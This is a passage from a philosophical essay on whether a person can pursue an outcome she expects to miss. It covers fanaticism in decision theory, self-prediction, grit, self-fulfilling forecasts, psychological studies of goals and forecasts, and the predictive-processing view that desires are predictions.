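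Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces their probability by 0.1 per cent, so your expected number of years grows almost tenfold. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of living through the night is less than one in a billion trillion.

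From this they derive a general result. Any theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain good, however great, and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize is so large that the small chance of it is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
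- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the same steps as the story. If a theory is not timid, the devil can always find a prize large enough to make the next small reduction in probability worthwhile. Enough reductions lower the probability from 1 to any level he likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

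One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility traces this idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had posed the St Petersburg paradox in 1713. The paradox concerns a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Ignoring very long runs of tails makes the expected payment finite. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also defends ignoring small probabilities, arguing that our evidence is often too coarse for us to judge how probable a very improbable outcome is, and that this sometimes gives us good reason to treat its probability as zero.

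The proposal would not affect the exam student, whose chances are far too large to ignore, but it is hard to state. In a lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but nobody should ignore all of them. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that supporters need a way to separate such harmless cases from the troublesome ones, and that one way of doing so leads back to fanaticism. Repeated attempts are also a problem. A million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, have about a 0.63 chance of at least one success, but someone who dismissed each attempt separately would never begin.

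Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. It groups outcomes by how good they are and, except to break ties, ignores the very best and very worst as long as their combined probability is below some threshold. This handles the lottery because all the winning tickets are grouped together, but it is still a form of timidity.

An upper limit on utility also leads to timidity. A utility defined as the chance of meeting a target has such a limit, because no chance can exceed 1. Suppose a guaranteed lifespan has a 0.9995 chance of meeting the target. A longer lifespan offered with probability 0.999 can then score at most 0.999, so the agent must turn it down even if it is a trillion years long.

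Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a raffle that gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that in one win out of a hundred a fault occurs and only 999 are saved. That looks like an obvious improvement. They then repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one fewer life if the fault occurs. After a thousand changes, a win with the fault saves nobody, and a win without it saves a number of lives with over a thousand digits. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.099. A timid theory can imply that the final raffle is no better than the original. Anyone who holds the theory must then deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement, or give up transitivity.

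Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that a reckless agent would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends ordinary caution, arguing that some of the arguments for fanaticism work only against crude versions of the moderate view, and that others also raise problems for fanatics.

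In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If so, two people could stop trading with the devil at different points and both be rational.

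## When the forecast depends on the agent's own confidence and effort

The exam student has a 0.20 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.05 chance if she does not. To forecast her result, she also has to consider whether she will study, which is up to her.

Compare her with a more able student who tends to put things off. This second student, the procrastinator, would have a 0.80 chance with study and 0.05 without it, but going by her record there is only a 0.20 chance that she will study. Her overall chance of passing is

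0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20

If the first student is sure to study, both students have the same credence in passing, and both expect to fail. The first expects this because the exam is too hard for her even at her best, while the procrastinator expects it because she predicts that she won't try. The procrastinator could raise her chance to 0.80 by trying. Philosophers disagree about whether she should treat her prediction as evidence like any other.

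### Deciding what to do and predicting it

People often decide or promise to do things that many people fail to do, such as giving up smoking. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić holds that promises must be sincere and decisions serious, and argues that both require believing that one will follow through, though the evidence may suggest that one won't. In the 3:16 AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić objects to the obvious compromise of promising only to try, because "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow, even though nobody can do more than try.

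In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler propose a way out, using the example of a runner who wants to enter a marathon. A lottery decides who gets a place, and she has an 80% chance of getting one. If she gets a place and nothing outside her control goes wrong, there is an 80% chance that she will run. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner can't treat them alike. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but "deciding" to run if she runs would not be a decision.

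She may also make her decision conditional on not injuring her ankle, but not on still feeling like running when the day comes, because an injured ankle would give her a reason not to run and wanting to stay in bed would not. The difference doesn't depend on her controlling her feelings better than her ankle. She can take precautions with both, by giving up basketball to protect her ankle and watching films about runners in the week before the race to stay motivated.

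Their argument that she may believe she will run, despite the odds, goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who predicts whether a politician will stand for office is trying to discover an answer that does not depend on his own reasoning, so he needs evidence for it.
2. When the runner considers whether she will run, the answer depends on what she decides.
3. So she can conclude "I will run" because there are good reasons to run, without having enough evidence that she will.

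Evidence about how many runners drop out still matters to her because it shows how hard the project is. She can use it to decide whether the race is worth the effort and how to train, but she should not use it to predict what she will do.

This view helps the original exam student less than it may seem to, because she can decide whether to study but not whether to pass. She may conclude that she will study, but she must then rely on evidence to estimate her chance of passing, which comes to 0.20. The view helps the procrastinator much more, because once she has decided to study, she can put her chance of passing at 0.80.

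Marušić and Schwenkler also argue that decision theory leaves the runner with an incoherent view of the future, because she concludes both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't. But this is incoherent only if deciding to run involves an outright belief that she will, which is the success-belief thesis. "I've decided to run, and there's about an 80% chance that I'll go through with it" sounds coherent and realistic. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that the 20% chance of failure may prevent her from *knowing* that she will run.

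### Planning around one's own weakness

The main difficulty for this view is that people sometimes need to predict their own behaviour to plan well. In a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. The worst is to accept and never write it, and his record suggests this would happen. If he ignores his record, he will accept.

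The procrastinating student faces a similar choice. Suppose she can have her phone locked away until the exam, which is worth −5 in itself but would raise her chance of studying from 0.20 to 0.90. As before, a pass is worth 100 and studying is worth −10 in itself.

| What she assumes about herself | Value without the lock | Value with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| She will study for certain | 70 | 65 |
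| She will study with probability 0.20, or 0.90 with the lock | 18 | 58.5 |

The lock is a waste of money if she takes it as settled that she will study, but an excellent purchase if she goes by her record. Marušić can reply that the lock also makes studying easier, which is a practical reason to buy it that doesn't depend on how likely she is to study. But a small saving in effort might not be worth the price. A task can also be difficult without being likely to fail. Someone moving a heavy wardrobe may find it very hard and have no doubt that he will manage. A gambler who arranges for casinos to ban him gives up the company of friends as well as the betting. He has a good reason to do that if he would otherwise probably relapse, and a much weaker one if quitting would merely be hard.

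The procrastinator can reasonably use both points of view at different times. On Monday, when she is deciding whether to buy the lock, she should predict what she will do on Saturday. On Saturday morning, with the book in front of her, the 0.20 chance that she will open it gives her no reason to leave it closed.

### Grit

Long projects are harder to divide into what is up to the agent and what is not. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) discuss people who give up a goal, such as a doctorate, that they value as much as ever. Philosophers usually explain this by weakness of will, but Morton and Paul think such people often quit because setbacks have convinced them that more effort will not be enough. A journal's rejection of a graduate student's paper is painful, but it is also evidence about her ability.

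Morton and Paul argue that Marušić's view hardly ever applies to such projects. He defines something as up to a person if she will not fail at it as long as she tries and keeps trying. A new doctoral student does not know whether this is true of a doctorate, and setbacks help her find out. Her commitment can still be sincere. She may turn down a well-paid job and move across the country to enrol while unsure that she will succeed. Morton and Paul hold that she can be committed even with fairly low expectations, if she believes success is possible. The exam student easily meets that condition.

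Their own account of how such a person can reasonably persist relies on *evidential thresholds*, the amounts of evidence people require before they change their minds. Morton and Paul hold that equally rational people can have different thresholds, especially when the evidence concerns a distant goal and is inconclusive. A student who has not yet chosen a subject may rule out English after one disastrous essay. Once she has committed to physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she can't succeed at it. A higher threshold protects her from giving up too soon. She still pays attention to the bad exam because it shows what she needs to work on, and if poor results continue, she will eventually lower her confidence sharply.

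Not all optimism is justified on this account. An adult who has often tried and failed to run a mile in ten minutes can't justify confidence by resolving to become a world-class runner, because the higher threshold does not apply to evidence she already has. Morton and Paul also think that people with little money may do better with a low threshold. For example, a student who relies on funding could lose it and have to leave college if he stays in a class that is going badly and then fails it.

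In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) raises a problem about students who think ahead. Suppose that before enrolling, a physics student judged that two bad results in her first year would leave her with a 0.30 chance of finishing. She enrols and gets two bad results. If her commitment now allows her a higher estimate, she has overruled her earlier judgement without learning anything that justifies the change. If it does not, the higher threshold benefits only students who failed to consider such setbacks in advance. Morton and Paul could rightly answer that nobody can foresee in detail how hard a doctorate will be, but it would still be odd if thinking ahead carefully left someone with less right to persevere.

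Marušić also doubts that the gritty student could explain herself to a guidance counsellor who asks why she should succeed where many others failed. Her true reason for staying confident would be that she has made a commitment, which is not evidence that she will succeed.

Marušić contrasts a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. He argues that *freedom* justifies the student's resilience, because her success depends at least partly on her efforts. She can respond to rejection by finding a better approach, whereas the gambler has no influence over the outcome.

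The contrast between the gambler and the graduate student is real, but it may not support his conclusion about belief. A loss at a slot machine is almost no evidence about the next play, so the gambler has no discouraging evidence to resist. His mistake is paying more for each play than it is worth. The graduate student does receive discouraging evidence, but she also learns how to improve her next paper. An ordinary forecast can account for both, so she does not need a special way of thinking about her future to persist. A higher threshold may still help people who overreact to bad news, but someone who revised her credences by the right amount after each setback would not need it.

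### Forecasts that confirm themselves

So far, the students' forecasts have not affected their chances of passing. Now suppose that a student studies only if she is at least 50% confident of passing. Her chance of passing is 70% if she studies and 10% if she does not.

| Her forecast | What she does | Her actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Studies | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | Studies | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | Does not study | 0.10 |
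| 0.10 | Does not study | 0.10 |

Two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.10, would each match the student's real chances exactly if she adopted them. If she begins at 0.55 and corrects her forecast in light of what she is doing, she will end up at 0.70. If she begins at 0.45, she will end up at 0.10. She can't choose between the two final forecasts by accuracy in this sense, because both are correct. Their expected squared errors do differ, and the pessimistic forecast has the smaller one. For a correct forecast *p*, this error is p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 at 0.70 and 0.09 at 0.10. A student who cared only about making small errors would therefore adopt the forecast of 0.10, which would make her likely to fail.

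She can abandon the pessimistic forecast without choosing a belief for its usefulness. Whichever forecast she holds, she can see that her chance is 0.70 if she studies and 0.10 if she does not. At the usual values, studying is worth 60 and not studying is worth 10. So she should study, and once she decides to, she should forecast 0.70. The pessimistic forecast stays accurate only while she lets it determine whether she studies. The original exam student can work hard with a forecast of 0.20 because she does not make studying depend on being confident.

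This solution fails when confidence affects performance directly. William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. He will jump well if he is confident, but if he doubts himself he will hesitate and may fall. Suppose his chance of success is 0.90 with confidence and 0.20 without it. He can't improve his chance while still in doubt, as a student can by studying. James concluded that in such cases it is wise to believe what one needs to be true, since the belief helps make it true. The climber's confidence would fit the facts once he had it, but any evidence he has for it beforehand depends on his already being confident. Confidence also won't help if the gap is too wide for him to jump.

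David Velleman's essay *Epistemic Freedom* gives a more general account of such beliefs. A person deciding whether to do something may be entitled to say either that she will or that she won't, because whichever she concludes will come true as a result. Her evidence does not require either answer. Velleman thinks this explains why the future seems open to us when we make decisions, even if prior causes determine our actions. Marušić and Schwenkler borrow his distinction between accepting a conclusion to reflect the truth and accepting it to make it true. The procrastinator can have this freedom to conclude either way about whether she will study, but neither student has it about whether she will pass, because concluding that she will pass does not ensure that she will.

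How often confidence matters in practice is less clear. Morton and Paul cite a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, which used a spatial reasoning test on which men usually do better than women. The difference effectively disappeared when participants had to answer every question, which suggests that low confidence had been leading some of them to skip questions. But Morton and Paul doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs explain much about perseverance, because believing that one will succeed at a long project is rarely enough to make it happen.

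Confidence can also lower the chance of success. Suppose another student relaxes when she is at least 50% confident, which leaves her with a 30% chance, and works hard when she is less confident, which gives her a 70% chance. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low, so no forecast matches the chance it produces as long as she follows this rule.

### Forecasting a choice while making it

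Some decision theorists reject a number used above, the procrastinator's credence that she will study. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the actions an agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One of their arguments concerns betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's credence by the price she would pay for a bet. Someone who would pay up to 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains has a credence of 0.6 in rain. They imagine offering the original exam student tickets that pay out if she does *not* study. Studying is worth 10 to her and not studying is worth 5.

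| Prize if she does not study | Most she would pay | Apparent credence that she will not study |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |

With a prize of 20, for example, she could buy the ticket, skip her studying and end up with 25 minus the price, which is better than 10 if the ticket costs less than 15. The price she will pay depends on whether the prize makes it worth changing her plans, so it does not measure a single credence. Levi also argued that if she knows she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she must be certain that she won't take the other option. That option is then no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

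James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002, and Alan Hájek replied in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure this credence. The student's sister could bet on whether the student will study without changing her own reasons for doing anything, and the student could agree with her sister's forecast. Levi's other argument confuses being certain that one won't do something with being unable to do it. Most people are certain that they won't set fire to their homes tonight, but they could.

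Joyce argued that people's beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling, as Velleman held, and help bring about their actions. But he agreed that these beliefs do not *justify* the actions. The expected value formula supports this, since it uses the student's chances of passing given each option, not the probability that she will choose either one. Marušić and Schwenkler complain that most of this debate concerns what decision theory should contain and neglects the problem ordinary people face. Even if Spohn and Levi were right, the exam student could still expect to fail, because passing isn't one of her options and she can give it a credence of 0.20 on the assumption that she studies.

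### Running for a train that has left

A more radical view is that expecting an outcome and intending it are the same thing. A writer on hypnosis defended this view in an online debate, starting from the example of a heater controller. Suppose the next temperature reading will be 60°F with the heater off and 70°F with it at full power. If the target is 65°F, the best controller runs the heater at half power and predicts 65°F. Its prediction equals its target, because if it predicted anything else it would change the power. The writer concluded that people, too, intend whatever they expect, so a competitor who expects to lose is intending to lose.

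One participant replied that he once ran as fast as he could for a train even though he was sure he was too late. He reached the platform a few minutes after the departure time but caught the train with seconds to spare, because it had been delayed and he hadn't known. He said he had intended to catch it without expecting to. He added that making two variables take the same value does not turn them into one variable, because if they were one, nobody would have to make them match.

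The writer answered that such conflicts always disappear when the case is described more precisely. Perhaps the runner expected only to arrive after the *scheduled* time, which is compatible with expecting the train to be late. Perhaps he intended to catch it if it was late, or intended to catch it regardless, without forming any particular expectation.

These descriptions could fit someone running for a train, but this runner said he thought he was too late, and the only reason offered for crediting him with some other expectation is that the theory requires one. A simpler explanation is that he may have thought a small chance was worth running for, like the traveller with a 0.02 chance of catching his train. He could think this while expecting to fail. His goal was still to catch the train, since he would have stopped if he had learned that it was cancelled.

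The heater shows why the two variables can differ. If the target is 75°F, the controller turns the heater to full power and predicts 70°F. The writer accepted that a device can't expect to reach a distant target at once, and said it then intends only to follow the best path towards it. But the target determines which path is best. If a designer replaced 75 with the predicted 70, the controller would stop heating once the room reached 70°F.

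The writer also described playing in the final of a school tournament. Convinced that he could not win, he resolved to take every point he could and concede none that he could prevent, and he won. He explained that he had stopped thinking about whether he would win. This is a plausible account of how he kept up his effort, but it changes the meaning of "expect", because for most of the match he still thought he would lose. If people expect whatever they direct their attention and effort towards, then they expect what they intend almost by definition, and it remains an open question whether they can intend what they think unlikely.

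Expecting to lose can often stop people from trying, but it doesn't follow that they intend to lose. Suppose the student who studies only when she is confident has given up and expects to fail. If she opens the exam and finds questions she can answer, she will answer them, whereas someone who meant to fail would leave them blank.

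## What studies of people show about goals, hopes and forecasts

When researchers ask students what grade they want and what grade they expect, the answers usually differ. *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* (Serra and DeMarree, 2016) asked 485 psychology students at Texas Tech University both questions near the end of a semester. The students first gave the mark out of 100 that they "realistically" wanted on the final exam, and then the mark they thought they would get. The table groups them by the mark they received.

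| Actual mark | Students | Average mark wanted | Average mark predicted | Average mark received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 71 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| 70–79 | 114 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 75.4 |
| 80–89 | 168 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 84.1 |
| 90–100 | 132 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 94.2 |

In every group, students on average wanted higher marks than they predicted, and in all but the strongest group they predicted higher marks than they got. Their predictions were much more closely related to the marks they wanted than to the marks they got. Among students who got the same mark, those who had wanted 10 marks more had typically predicted about 7.6 marks more. Among students who had wanted the same mark, those who scored 10 marks more had typically predicted only about 1.1 marks more.

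Serra and DeMarree conclude that desires inflate forecasts, but their data also fit other explanations. The word "realistically" in the question about desired marks gave students a reason to lower their wishes to match their forecasts, and a self-confident student may give high answers to both questions. In two smaller studies, with 59 and 60 students, Serra and DeMarree asked for the desired mark before an exam and the predicted mark after it, and the two were still linked. In the second of these, which covered four exams, the mark students wanted fell by about two with each exam, but their predictions did not fall.

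Serra and DeMarree describe an experiment by Nicholas Soderstrom and David McCabe that gives better evidence about cause. Participants studied pairs of items for a memory test and only then learned how many points the researchers had randomly assigned to each pair. They predicted that they would remember the valuable pairs better, although it was too late to study them harder and they did not remember them better. Psychologists call this the desirability bias. According to *Not by desire alone*, many early reports of the bias were open to doubt, but later demonstrations have eased those doubts.

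The bias makes people's forecasts less trustworthy, but it doesn't support the idea that desires are forecasts, because a desire can distort a forecast only if the two are distinct. People also don't always put much trust in their inflated forecasts. In *Grade prediction in the middle east*, weak students overestimated their exam grades but had little confidence in their estimates, and they lowered those estimates after taking the exam.

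A predicted mark also doesn't show how likely a student thinks she is to get the mark she wants. A student who wants 90 and predicts 84 might give herself a 0.30 chance of reaching 90, or almost none, and these studies did not measure this probability.

### Aspirations and expectations

In education research, a young person's *aspiration* is the level of schooling they want to reach, and their *expectation* is the level they predict they will reach. In *A Person-Centered Analysis of Adolescent Multicultural Socialization Niches and Academic Functioning*, adolescents used the same seven-step scale to rate how far they would like to go in school and how far they thought they would go. The average aspiration was 5.24, between a four-year degree and a master's. The average expectation was 4.47, between a two-year and a four-year degree.

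The nonprofit YouthTruth found a similar gap among American high school seniors in 2023. The sample was 25,000 students, according to Georgetown University. Inside Higher Ed reports that 74% wanted to go to college and 66% thought they would. Among American Indian and other Indigenous students, 58% wanted to go and 44% thought they would.

Subtracting one percentage from the other can understate the mismatch. At least 8% of the students must have wanted to go to college without expecting to. But if some expected to go without wanting to, perhaps because their parents insisted, the true share was higher and could have been as high as 34%. Comparing each student's two answers is better. *One in six high school students want a bachelor's degree* (2023), a University of Georgia summary of research published in *Educational Policy*, does this and finds that about 17% of American high school students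 want the degree but do not expect to get it.

Researchers sometimes conflate wanting an outcome with expecting it. The Pell Institute reports that the share of American students who expected to earn at least a bachelor's degree fell from 72% in 2002 to 44% in 2022, and calls this a decline in *aspirations*. Students might want degrees as much as before but be more doubtful about getting them. Asking people what they can achieve may not show what they expect either. *Do high aspirations lead to better outcomes?* reports that 88% of a sample of adolescents in Peru wanted a university or postgraduate education, and that 89% of the sample said they could achieve the level they wanted. Some of them may still have doubted that they would, just as the exam student could truthfully say that she *can* pass even if she doubts that she will.

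None of these surveys shows that the students who want a degree have it as a goal, because a teenager may want a degree and do nothing to get one. To find out whether people pursue outcomes they do not expect, a researcher has to record their forecasts and then check whether they work toward those outcomes anyway.

### Even odds and hard goals

Psychologists have long disagreed about how effort depends on the chance of success. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that

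motivation = motive × P × (1 − P)

Here "motive" is how strongly a person is disposed to seek achievement, and P is her credence that she will succeed. The last term is the value of succeeding, which Atkinson took to be greater for harder tasks because people are prouder of succeeding at them. With a motive of 1, motivation reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.50, and falls to 0.09 when P is 0.10 or 0.90. The exam student's P is 0.20, so her motivation would be 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Although motivation in this theory is highest at even odds, hers is the same as that of someone whose P is 0.80.

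In the formula, motivation peaks at even odds only if pride is all that is at stake. If passing also brings a qualification worth 0.5 on the same scale, however hard the exam was, motivation is P × (1.5 − P), which peaks at P = 0.75. The formula also leaves out how much effort changes the chance of success.

Atkinson tested the prediction on female college students, who competed for small cash prizes in two 20-minute tasks. He varied the odds by telling each woman how many rivals she had and how many prizes there were. The women did best when the odds were intermediate. He also predicted that people who mainly fear failure would try hardest at even odds if they had to do a task. If they could choose the task, they would pick either a very easy one or a nearly hopeless one, which nobody is embarrassed to fail. A person who picks a nearly hopeless task for this reason is aiming to avoid embarrassment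 rather than to succeed, and she can be confident of achieving that goal.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory seems to contradict Atkinson's. It holds that people perform better with harder goals, provided they are committed to them and have the necessary ability. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for an Australian professional body, cites a study by Anson and Madras in which people with difficult walking goals walked more than people with easy ones, even if they fell short. In both experiments in *Make or break*, participants completed more trials of a demanding mental task when their goals were more challenging.

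Locke and Latham reconciled goal-setting theory with theories that link effort to confidence by distinguishing comparisons between people with different goals from comparisons between more and less confident people with the same goal. The figures below are invented to show how both patterns can hold at once.

| Goal | Less confident person | More confident person |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 10 puzzles | 0.60 chance, solves 10 | 0.95 chance, solves 12 |
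| Solve 20 puzzles | 0.05 chance, solves 14 | 0.30 chance, solves 17 |

In each row, the more confident person solves more puzzles. But both people with the harder goal solve more than either person with the easier goal, even though they are less likely to reach their goal. Someone aiming to solve 20 has a reason to carry on after the tenth. Within a row, the more confident person may do better because confidence helps, as in a self-fulfilling forecast, or because able people are rightly more confident.

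This explains how low confidence can go with high effort, but it doesn't explain Atkinson's peak. Locke and Latham pointed out that he had manipulated the odds without measuring the goals people set themselves. A woman who heard that she had many rivals learned that she would probably lose, but she got no definite target and may have set herself a lower one.

*Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* describes motivation intensity theory, which holds that people put in no more effort than a task requires. Their effort therefore rises with difficulty until they think success is impossible or not worth the trouble, and then it drops. On this theory, effort doesn't drop just because the chance of success falls below 50%. The exam student should work harder than someone with an easy exam, as long as she thinks passing is possible and worth the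 work.

Experiments with hard goals are closer to her case than surveys, because they measure behaviour. But a hard goal does not guarantee a low forecast. Anson and Madras's walkers may have expected to reach their targets, just as the weak students in Texas expected good marks. In the most relevant experiments, researchers record people's confidence before they start, and the group with the harder goal is less confident but works harder. Even in these experiments, some participants may want only to do as well as they can, and use the researcher's target as a guide.

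### Stretch goals

Some managers deliberately set "stretch goals", which their organisations will probably miss. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that tested such goals in a computer simulation of a start-up airline. Participants ran the airline three times, for ten simulated years each time, and decided how many aircraft to order, how many people to hire and what fares to charge. The first experiment used 39 teams of managers on an executive business course. The second used 59 university students, who worked alone and earned bonuses for meeting their profit targets.

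The researchers randomly assigned each team or student a moderate or a stretch goal for total profit. They based the levels on earlier trials in which people simply did their best. About half of those people reached the moderate level and about a tenth reached the stretch level, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. The table gives third-round profits in millions of dollars.

| | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
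|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 | 315 | 144 | 820 |
| Median profit | 120 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Mean profit | 113 | 144 | 149 | 359 |
| Standard deviation | 113 | 219 | 114 | 533 |

Only 19% of the managers' teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals met them. Stretch goals clearly increased the spread of profits. A few participants did extremely well, while many others ended up far below their target or near bankruptcy. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in mean or median profit, although the students' mean profit was more than twice as high with the stretch goal. But with so few participants and such widely scattered results, there could still be a sizeable difference.

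If that difference is real, someone who cared only about average profit should choose the stretch goal while expecting to miss it. A cautious person might still refuse the stretch goal, because the students' profits varied more relative to their mean with it. Mean profit was 1.31 times its standard deviation with the moderate goal and 0.67 times with the stretch goal.

Harder goals may have helped less here than in simpler tasks because running an airline well takes more than hard work. Students with stretch goals were more likely to change a decision by more than 30% from one quarter to the next. Such drastic changes in strategy could greatly improve results, but they could also fail.

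Gary and colleagues write that many participants abandoned their stretch goals, but they do not give a number. Their evidence comes from the students, who filled in a questionnaire about their commitment before each round. Among those with the stretch goal, average commitment fell from 5.39 before the first round to 3.99 before the third. Among those with the moderate goal it went from 5.75 to 6.12. The researchers then estimated what the students were really aiming for with the formula

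aspiration = C × assigned goal + (1 − C) × previous profit

where C is commitment on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a student with a commitment of 0.5 who had made $100 million would have an estimated aspiration of 0.5 × 820 + 0.5 × 100 = $460 million. The average estimate for the stretch group was $438 million, or 47% below the assigned goal. But the formula assumes that less committed people aim closer to their past results, so it cannot also be evidence that they do. The fall in commitment is firmer evidence, because the students reported it themselves.

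The researchers did not ask participants how likely they were to succeed. By the third round, a student who had twice finished far below $820 million had good reason to expect to fail again. If she was still trying to reach the target, she was in much the same position as the exam student. We cannot tell from the experiment how many such students there were.

### Lowering a goal and giving it up

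*How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* (Theobald, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people generally raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The further people exceeded or missed a goal, the more they tended to raise or lower it, with a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In studies that looked only at failures, the correlation was 0.43.

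Confidence seems to be an important link between feedback and goals. Tolli and Schmidt manipulated the feedback that participants received in an anagram experiment. Negative feedback made participants less confident, and the less confident ones set lower goals. So forecasts influence goals, but a goal is not simply a forecast, because people do not always lower their goals when they become more pessimistic. Theobald and colleagues describe a study by Campion and Lord in which many students who had missed the grade they wanted on one midterm aimed higher on the next to make up for the shortfall. They usually lowered their goal for the whole course only after repeated failures. In another study, people were less inclined to lower goals that were important to them, and some raised them after failing.

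Lowering a target is different from giving up, since a student who aims for 60 instead of 80 may still be trying to pass. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) covers 235 studies of how people adjust their goals, including by abandoning them, when they run into difficulty. Factors that made a goal less attractive or less attainable had a correlation of only 0.14 with giving up. The correlation was 0.36 for an "action crisis", in which a person starts to consider whether to go on after repeated obstacles. It was 0.09 for a lack of resources or of control over the outcome, but there were so few studies of this that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.33.

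These small correlations do not show that people rarely give up on goals they think unreachable. Most of the findings on giving up come from a questionnaire about how readily people let go of goals in general, so they do not record anyone abandoning a particular goal. The results also varied greatly between studies, and the reviewers rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality. The correlations also do not show whether people give up when further effort stops being worthwhile.

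People who let go of goals more readily report somewhat less anxiety (a correlation of −0.21) and depression (−0.14). Letting go may bring relief, though less anxious people may also find it easier to let go. Some of the theories in the review distinguish between giving up in action and giving up in thought, and predict that people will suffer if they do one without the other. For example, a student who has left college but still longs for her degree has given up only in action, because she still desires the degree even though it is no longer her goal.

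## The proposal that goals are predictions

The students in Texas wanted higher marks than they predicted, which suggests that a description of each student needs both a wish and a forecast. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that a single kind of state can be both. They defend active inference or related theories, which philosophers call predictive processing. In these theories, a desire is one of the brain's predictions.

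### Two ways to remove a mismatch

1. The brain contains a model of the body and its surroundings, which generates predictions about the signals that the senses will deliver.
2. The brain compares these predictions with the signals that arrive. The difference is the *prediction error*.
3. It reduces the error either by revising the model or by acting, so that the signals change to match the prediction.

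Suppose a man expects his tea to be hot, takes a sip and finds it lukewarm. He can conclude that it has gone cold, or he can heat it up. Either way, his next sip will match his prediction.

The model has many levels, each of which predicts the activity of the one below (Dewhurst 2017, *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*). When a cat walks behind a fence, a high level may predict a whole cat, while lower levels predict the parts of it that come into view.

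"Prediction" has an unusual meaning here. In a review of the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty*, Holton notes that Clark means automatic, unconscious guesses rather than conscious predictions. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, explain that these guesses are often about the signals arriving at that moment rather than the future. The exam student's forecast, by contrast, is conscious and concerns a result she will learn weeks later.

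### How a prediction could move an arm

The proposal works best for bodily movement. Neuroscientists traditionally described the motor cortex as sending commands to the muscles. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argue that it instead sends predictions of what the body will feel through proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking.

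Suppose a man has bent his elbow by 30 degrees and is about to bend it to 90.

1. His motor cortex predicts the signals that his muscles would send at 90 degrees.
2. Receptors in his arm send the signals for 30 degrees.
3. Nerve cells in his spinal cord in effect subtract one set of signals from the other, and the difference makes the muscle contract.
4. The difference shrinks as the elbow bends, and at 90 degrees the reflex stops producing any force.

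If the reflex removed half of the remaining error at each step, the elbow would go from 30 degrees to 60, 75, 82.5 and so on. The brain would not have to work out in advance how hard each muscle should pull. Parr and colleagues connect this account with an old explanation of Ouija boards, that expecting strongly enough that one's hand will move can make it move.

The account also fits some medical evidence. Damage to the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord often leaves patients with exaggerated reflexes, and Parr and colleagues infer that the pathway normally weakens these reflexes. But this does not show that the pathway's signals are predictions, because they could also be described as targets, like the setting on a thermostat. Parr and colleagues treat the predicted state and the preferred state as equivalent, and they consider several rival theories of movement largely compatible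 with their own. The account's success therefore shows that a target can guide an arm, which few people would dispute, but it does not show whether the target is also a belief.

### Precision

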